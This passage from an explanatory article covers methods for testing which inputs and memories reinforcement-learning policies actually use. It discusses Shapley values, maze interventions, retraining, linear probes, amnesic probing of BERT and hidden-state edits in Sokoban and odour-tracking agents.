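The middle row is zero at the first junction because both turns are equally good there. At the second junction, a car turning at random would average (9 − 1)/2 = 4 points, and the two features share the remaining 5. In this calculation, the car lacks the information only at the junction in question and acts normally everywhere else. The bottom row compares each junction's 8 or 9 points with the average of 8.5.

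The distance gets half the credit for every turn, even though the car follows only the arrows. Shapley values gave the sensor S undeserved credit in the same way. If we instead filled in the missing feature from a randomly chosen junction, regardless of the other feature, the arrow would score 0.5 for the first turn and the distance would score 0. These scores correctly reflect which feature the car uses, but computing them requires showing the car a left arrow with a distance of 10 miles, a sign that does not exist.

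Beechey and colleagues prefer the version that uses only real states. They argue that a policy's response to an undefined state cannot be interpreted, and that neural networks usually make some use of every input anyway, so few features would deserve exactly zero credit. Their version describes which information goes with which action, but giving the arrow and the distance equal credit is wrong for an analyst who wants to know what the policy uses.

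A feature with little influence on an agent's decisions can still matter to its performance. In *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a Shapley-based method ranked the previous action lowest among the features used by agents defending a computer network, but removing it noticeably affected their performance.

### Changing the environment

The analyst can change the simulated world and let the simulator calculate what the agent senses, instead of altering the network's inputs directly. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) did this with agents in small grid mazes. One maze was shaped like a T, with a reward at the end of one arm and a floor of either grass or sand. Agent A had trained only in mazes where each type of floor was always paired with the same reward side, while agent B had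 trained with all four combinations of floor and reward side.

In mazes where floor and reward matched as usual, both agents went to the reward about 99% of the time. Recordings of these runs could not have shown which cue either agent followed. Déletang and colleagues then moved the reward at random. Agent B still found it 99.6% of the time, but agent A went to the correct side in only about half of the runs. When they changed the floor at random instead, agent A followed the floor 99% of the time and agent B about half the time, as chance would predict. (The paper's text pairs sand with the left side and its table of results pairs grass with the left, but the conclusion is the same either way.)

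A second experiment tested memory. A patch of grass or sand at the start of a wide corridor showed which way to turn at the end, and the agents could see only one tile around them. One agent was recurrent and the other had no memory, yet both turned the correct way at least 97% of the time. Partway along, Déletang and colleagues pushed the agents to the opposite wall. The recurrent agent still reached the correct end 99.6% of the time. The agent without memory did so in only 10.7% of runs after one cue and 0.4% after the other. It had been using the cue to choose a wall, then following whichever wall was beside it.

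Behaviour that seems to require memory may come from an agent that stores information in its surroundings. A plume tracker could do something similar by turning to a particular angle to the wind, which its wind sensor would then measure at every later step.

An environment intervention usually changes several inputs at once. When Singh and colleagues changed the wind direction to separate it from the plume's centreline, they also changed both wind readings and, later, the pattern of odour. The experiment shows what in the environment guides the agents, but not which input determines their actions at each step.

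### Choosing realistic replacements

Shuffling can create impossible inputs for a policy just as it does for a classifier, and the policy then has to extrapolate. The sepsis policy is an extreme case because its model contains only 716 clinical states, so nearly every shuffled row describes a patient who doesn't exist in the model. The network has four layers of 512 units and over 800,000 weights, easily enough to memorise the correct treatment for each state without learning a sensible rule for anything in between. Gross points out that past doses and the patient's condition are linked in the model, and worries that the policy could fail where they aren't. Shuffling the doses breaks this link, which also makes the test hard to interpret.

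A recurrent policy can also receive an input that contradicts its memory. When an odour-tracking agent flies at top speed, the simplified wind formula given earlier puts w_x between −3.0 and −2.0. Shuffling might replace that value with −0.3, as if the agent were barely moving, while the hidden state still reflects fast flight. The agent's reaction to this mismatch would be weak evidence of how it normally uses the wind.

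Fixed replacements have similar problems. The average of a left arrow and a right arrow is no arrow at all, and a special value for "unknown" means nothing to a network that never saw it in training, as Beechey and colleagues note. Several other choices are safer:

- *Matched states.* The analyst looks for recorded states that differ in the feature but are nearly the same in everything else, including the hidden state, and exchanges the feature's values between them.
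- *Whole groups.* She replaces inputs that belong together, such as the two wind components, with a pair from a single moment.
- *Whole stretches.* For a policy with memory, she replaces several seconds of observations with a stretch that begins from a similar situation.
- *A changed environment.* She moves an object or turns the wind, and the simulator produces consistent inputs.

If two inputs always agree in the recordings, no matched states exist, and redrawing one input given the other changes nothing, as with a classifier. The analyst has to separate them in the environment, as Déletang and colleagues did with the floor and the reward, or accept testing the policy outside its experience. That may still be worth doing, since Agent A had never seen the unusual mazes either, and its consistent preference for the floor was informative because it held up there.

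A realistic change to the inputs can also help identify what a policy remembers. The odour readings determine the time since last odour, but that time is not itself an input, so an analyst cannot shuffle it directly. The two agents described earlier start searching at the same moment after losing the odour, one because it counts steps and the other because it averages the concentration. The analyst can tell them apart by making the source ten times weaker. If every whiff stays above the detection threshold and she keeps the flight path the same, the timing of the whiffs does not change, so only the agent that averages the concentration starts searching earlier.

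### Training new agents with less

Researchers can also train a new agent without an input from the start. In the odour study, Singh and colleagues did this with memory by training the non-recurrent networks mentioned earlier, which received only the last 2 to 12 observations. They selected 30 of these networks, five for each history length. When the wind changed direction, networks with longer histories reached the source significantly more often. In constant wind, history length made no significant difference.

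Memory may not be the only reason the recurrent agents did better, because they also trained for 5 million steps and the others for 2 million. Even the longest history covered less than half a second, whereas a recurrent network can retain information for much longer. The comparison among the networks without recurrence is fairer, because they all trained for the same number of steps.

Other researchers have trained odour-searching agents by Q-learning, which builds a table of how much future reward each action brings in each situation. The agents received only the mean wind direction and the odour's strength and frequency over a recent window of time. A window of about 20 steps worked best. Agents with shorter windows mistook ordinary gaps in the plume for its edge and began searching too early, while those with longer windows were slow to detect that they had left the plume. When their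 actions could also depend on how long the window had been empty of odour, the agents learned a better way of finding the plume again than any of the fixed search patterns in the comparison.

Such results show what helps with the task, but not that Singh and colleagues' agents keep track of the same quantities, because a new agent can learn to solve the task differently. If S is an exact copy of M, an agent trained without M can act on S and do just as well, even though the original agent's actions depend entirely on M. A new agent may also do badly only because it has not trained for long enough. Beechey and colleagues add that retraining is a different learning problem, and that if the original policy was far from optimal, the new one may not resemble it at all.

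Retraining supports one inference about the original agent. If no policy without memory can reach the source as often as the original agent does, the original must use some kind of memory. Failed training runs support this only as far as they rule out a better policy without memory, so the restricted agents should get at least as much training and as many random starts as the original.

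## Changing the policy's internal state

The time since last odour is not an input to the odour-tracking policy. If the policy tracks it, it does so in its hidden state, so an analyst has to change the hidden state to find out whether the action depends on the time since last odour.

Researchers look for such a record with a probe, a simple model trained to read a variable from a network's activity. A linear probe multiplies each unit's value by a weight and adds up the results. If the probe is accurate on held-out episodes, the variable is decodable, but the policy may not use it. Suppose two units of a hidden state both hold the memory M, neither affects the other, and the policy chooses its action from the first unit alone. A probe can read M perfectly from either unit, but only changing the first unit changes the action.

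Measures of information have the same limit. *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (Marstaller, Hintze and Adami, 2012) defines representation as the information that an agent's internal states carry about its surroundings beyond what its sensors show. If M records something the sensors no longer detect, then M fully represents it by this definition, even though M is unused.

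Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues trained agents with a 512-unit hidden state to forage in a simulated world (*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, 2025). Linear models could estimate an agent's past or future position from that state, up to 50 to 100 steps away. The researchers interpret this as evidence of memory and planning, but they never edited the hidden state. An agent that keeps walking in one direction has a predictable future position even if it doesn't plan.

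The researchers did train new agents without the extra objective that trained the network to output the agent's position. Position could no longer be decoded above chance, and the new agents did worse in large arenas. The objective evidently helped the agents learn, but like other retraining tests, this one doesn't show that the original agents used their stored position to choose where to go.

### Removing information from a network

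The contrast between encoded and used information comes largely from research on language models. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, uses grammatical properties, such as a word's part of speech, to predict the word. They fitted a linear probe for a property, removed the directions the probe read from BERT's activity, and fitted another probe to what was left. They repeated this until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common class. Then they measured how well BERT's last step could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

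| Property | Probe accuracy (baseline) | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
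| Type of name | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries were easy to decode, but removing them did no damage. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage that removal caused. The random control matters most for grammatical relations, because removing them takes out 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activity, which destroys nearly everything. Only the five points lost beyond the random control count as evidence about grammar.

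Even if removing information at one point in a network has no effect, the network may still use that information elsewhere. When Elazar and colleagues instead hid the word BERT had to predict and removed information about phrase boundaries from its middle layers, its predictions got somewhat worse.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found a similar gap in a recurrent network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes. By the final step, probes could read features of the solution with about 90% accuracy. Removing the directions the probes read changed the network's behaviour about as little as removing random directions, while changing the full state had much larger effects.

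An analyst can set a variable to another value instead of removing it. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) compared the two approaches in language models and found that setting a new value tends to change the target variable more completely and more reliably. With every method compared, edits that changed the target more completely also disturbed other information more.

### The steps of a test

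For an agent, a test of this kind has five steps:

1. Fit a probe to hidden states from some episodes and check it on others. A second probe that receives only the current observation shows how much of the accuracy depends on memory.
2. Write down which action the policy should take, and when, if it uses the variable and the variable has the new value.
3. Edit the hidden state so that the probe reads the new value.
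4. Run the policy onward from the edited state and from an unedited copy, under the same conditions.
5. Repeat with random edits of the same size, and compare how often the predicted change occurs.

If a linear probe has weights w and reads the value T from the hidden state h, the smallest edit that makes it read T* is

h' = h + (T* − T) w / |w|²

For example, a probe with weights of 30 and 40 outputs a time of 10 steps when its two input units have values of 0.2 and 0.1. To raise the output to 40, the analyst adds 30 × 30/2,500 = 0.36 to the first unit and 30 × 40/2,500 = 0.48 to the second. The new values, 0.56 and 0.58, give 16.8 + 23.2 = 40.

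The second step matters because an edit can have a large effect on one outcome and none on another. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes a language model that reasons in writing and mentions several candidate answers along the way. Just before one such mention, the experimenters replaced the model's full state at one layer with its state from before it mentioned a different candidate. The model mentioned that other candidate next in 70% of 397 cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without intervention. An analyst who chose the outcome after seeing these results could have reported either a large effect or almost none.

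The outcome measured should also be the agent's action rather than the probe's reading. In *Reading the Room*, Aadithiyan (2026) studied a recurrent world model, a network that predicts what an agent will observe next. One direction in its hidden state tracked how often its recent predictions had been wrong. Removing that direction lowered the probe's score by 0.586, a larger effect than removing any of 50 random directions. But the probe reads this direction, so removing it was bound to change the score. The edit also affected later readings, which shows that the network carried the change forward. However, the model's next-step predictions did not clearly change in any of five training runs. The recorded actions came from a random policy, so they could not have depended on the hidden state.

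The immediate response is not enough to judge an edit to a recurrent network's internal state. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) requires the edit to produce the intended sequence of later states. The result must also differ from the results of making no edit, a random edit or an edit aimed at the wrong value.

### Editing the plans of a Sokoban agent

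In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 board. The agent has three recurrent layers, each with 32 numbers for every square.

Bush and colleagues looked for two variables at each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. Linear probes predicted both variables from a square's 32 numbers far better than probes given the board itself.

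The researchers built levels with a short route and a long route, either for the agent or for a box. Without an edit, the agent chooses the short one. At every step, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the squares on the short route. They also added the weights for the desired direction at the start of the long route, until the agent or the box had taken that turn. An edit counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels of each type, five trained probes and five random ones with weights of similar size. The table gives the success rates.

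| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probes | Agent's route, random probes | Box's route, trained probes | Box's route, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits often worked too, probably because anything that disrupts the short route can send the agent down the only other one. The 56% success rate for boxes in the first layer is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. For the agent's own route, the trained probes succeeded about three times as often as the random ones, which is strong evidence that the policy uses the information they detect. But both variables describe what the agent is about to do. A record of a past event, such as losing an odour, is less directly tied to the agent's next action and may be harder to test.

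Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, edited an agent's memory, which is stored in its hidden state. The agent sees only the nearest squares of a maze and solves the same maze repeatedly, keeping its hidden state between attempts. It typically took about 250 steps to settle on the best route when it started with an empty memory, and about 50 when it started with the hidden state from a run that had already settled.

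They then found the combinations of units that correlated most closely with the shape of the agent's route. Keeping these and randomising everything else preserved the gain, while randomising only these eliminated it. This locates the agent's knowledge of the maze, but it doesn't show which individual variables the agent stores, because the combinations describe whole routes.

### Tracing causes in very small agents

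In a very small network, an analyst can calculate the causes of an action exactly. Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019), in *When is an action caused from within?*, evolved simulated agents with at most eight nodes, each either on or off: two sensors, two motors and four hidden nodes. The agents move left or right to catch falling blocks of some sizes and avoid others. A table lists the network's next state for every possible current state. From this table, the researchers worked out which nodes brought about each motor's state and how strongly. When a single node causes a single effect, the strength in bits is

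α = log₂ [p(cause | effect) / p(cause)]

For the agent whose action always equals M, this gives log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit for M. The sensor S gets 0 even if it matched M in every recording, because the table also covers combinations of S and M that never occurred.

A connection can matter at one moment and not at another. In one example, a sensor connected to both motors did not contribute to the state of either at one step, but did at a later step in the same trial.

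Juel and colleagues compared a baseline task with two harder versions. In one, the agents had only one sensor, so they needed more memory to tell the blocks apart. Hidden nodes made up a larger share of the causes of these agents' actions than in the baseline, both one step back and when the researchers traced causes of causes over 15 steps. In the other version, the agents kept both sensors but had to sort four sizes of block instead of two. More nodes contributed directly to each action, but the hidden nodes' share stayed close to the baseline. Of the 50 one-sensor populations, the main comparison used only the 11 that reached 80% success.

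The method does not scale to the odour agents. Eight on-off nodes have 256 possible states, but 64 would have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and the odour agents' units take continuous values. The method also identifies important nodes rather than variables, so an analyst would still have to find out what each node represented.

### How an edit can mislead

Editing the policy's internal state to change one variable may also change correlated variables. Suppose two linear probes have weight vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8. An edit along the first probe's direction that raises its reading by 1 also raises the second probe's reading by 0.8. The analyst can remove the shared part of the edit to leave the second reading unchanged, but the edit must then be 1.67 times as long to have the same effect on the first.

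Elazar and colleagues checked for such side effects by restoring the removed property to BERT and retraining its last step. Word accuracy recovered for most properties, but for grammatical relations it reached only 73.8%, so the removal had destroyed other information. Neither method protects a variable that the analyst hasn't thought of. It helps to choose moments when variables that usually change together have not, such as after an unusually weak whiff.

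*The edit may push activity outside its normal range.* As with unrealistic inputs, the policy's response is then weak evidence of how it normally works. Random edits of equal size are only a partial control. In the odour agents, at most eight principal components hold 90% of the variation in the 64 units. On average, only 12.5% of a random direction's squared length lies within eight components, so most of a random edit goes in directions where activity hardly varies. A fairer control uses random directions within the normal variation.

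Aadithiyan's remedy was to take the value along the probe's direction from another real state, but this can still produce a state that never occurs. Suppose the first of two units holds M but has no effect on the action, while the second is always 0 but would change the action if it rose. A probe that weights both equally reads M perfectly. Inserting the value along its direction from (1, 0) into (0, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5). The second unit now changes the action, so the policy wrongly appears to use the first. Copying in a whole hidden state from a similar moment avoids this problem, but it also changes every other variable in memory.

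*Redundancy may hide the effect of a change.* Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020), in *How Do You Act?*, set blocks of units to zero in networks that control simulated poles and pendulums. In one balancing task, switching off up to half of the first layer generally did no harm. They suggest that the network had spare units or that other units carried the same information. Similarly, a policy with two copies of a variable might ignore a change to one of them. In BERT, later layers partly recovered information that Elazar and colleagues had removed from earlier ones.

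If the policy may hold backup copies of the information, an analyst can edit every copy she finds, repeat the edit at each step as Bush and colleagues did, and check whether the probe's reading returns to its old value. If the reading returns and the action doesn't change, the result is inconclusive.

### A proposed test for the odour agents

Singh and colleagues suggest that the time since the last odour "may be involved" in switching between modes of flight, but they did not test this by editing the hidden state. Agent 3 would be a good first agent to test, because it becomes lost after about 35 steps without odour, and its speed and turns then change visibly.

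The analyst would fit one probe to the time since the last odour and others to head direction and the two moving averages. She would choose moments from different episodes when the agent last smelled odour 10 steps earlier, and copy the simulation twice at each one. In one copy, she would edit the hidden state just after it updates, so that both the action and the next update depend on the new values. The edit would change the output of the time probe but not the outputs of the other three. She would set the odour input to zero in both copies for the next 60 steps, so that new odour could not reset the time since the last odour.

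If the policy runs on a stored clock, the edited clock should keep counting from its new value:

| Actual steps since odour | Stored time after the edit | Predicted start of lost flight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 (no edit) | 25 steps later |
| 10 | 20 | 15 steps later |
| 10 | 30 | 5 steps later |
| 10 | 40 | at once |
| 45 | 10 | stops, then resumes 25 steps later |

The 35-step threshold is approximate, so the size of the shift matters more than exactly when lost flight begins. Each step added to the clock should make lost flight begin one step earlier. General damage to the network might cause odd behaviour, but it is unlikely to produce this pattern. The analyst must identify lost flight from turns and speeds alone, because the published modes depend on the actual time since the last odour and would be the same in both copies.

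For comparison, she would make random edits of the same size that stay within the normal range of activity, and edits that change only the average concentration. She would also transplant whole hidden states from moments with similar wind and head direction but a different time since the last odour. Each agent needs its own probes and predictions, because the threshold is 25 steps for agents 2 and 5, 30 for agent 1 and 38 for agent 4.

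The researcher should first test the procedure on an agent whose workings she knows. *Smart strategies to navigate turbulent odor plumes reorienting to local wind* (2026) describes an agent whose internal state is a single number, the time since it last detected odour. She could mix that number into a list of 64 values, together with an average concentration that the policy ignores. If the procedure works, editing the time should change the agent's behaviour, and editing the average should not.

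The result would be evidence against a stored clock in agent 3 if the probe's output kept advancing from the edited value but lost flight began at the same time as it does after random edits. The measurements would have to be precise enough to rule out even a small shift, such as 5 steps where a clock would cause a shift of 20. The policy might still use the stored time for something other than starting lost flight. If transplanting a whole hidden state started lost flight at once, but changing only the stored time had no effect, the switch would probably depend on another variable in memory, such as the average concentration or the distance from the plume.
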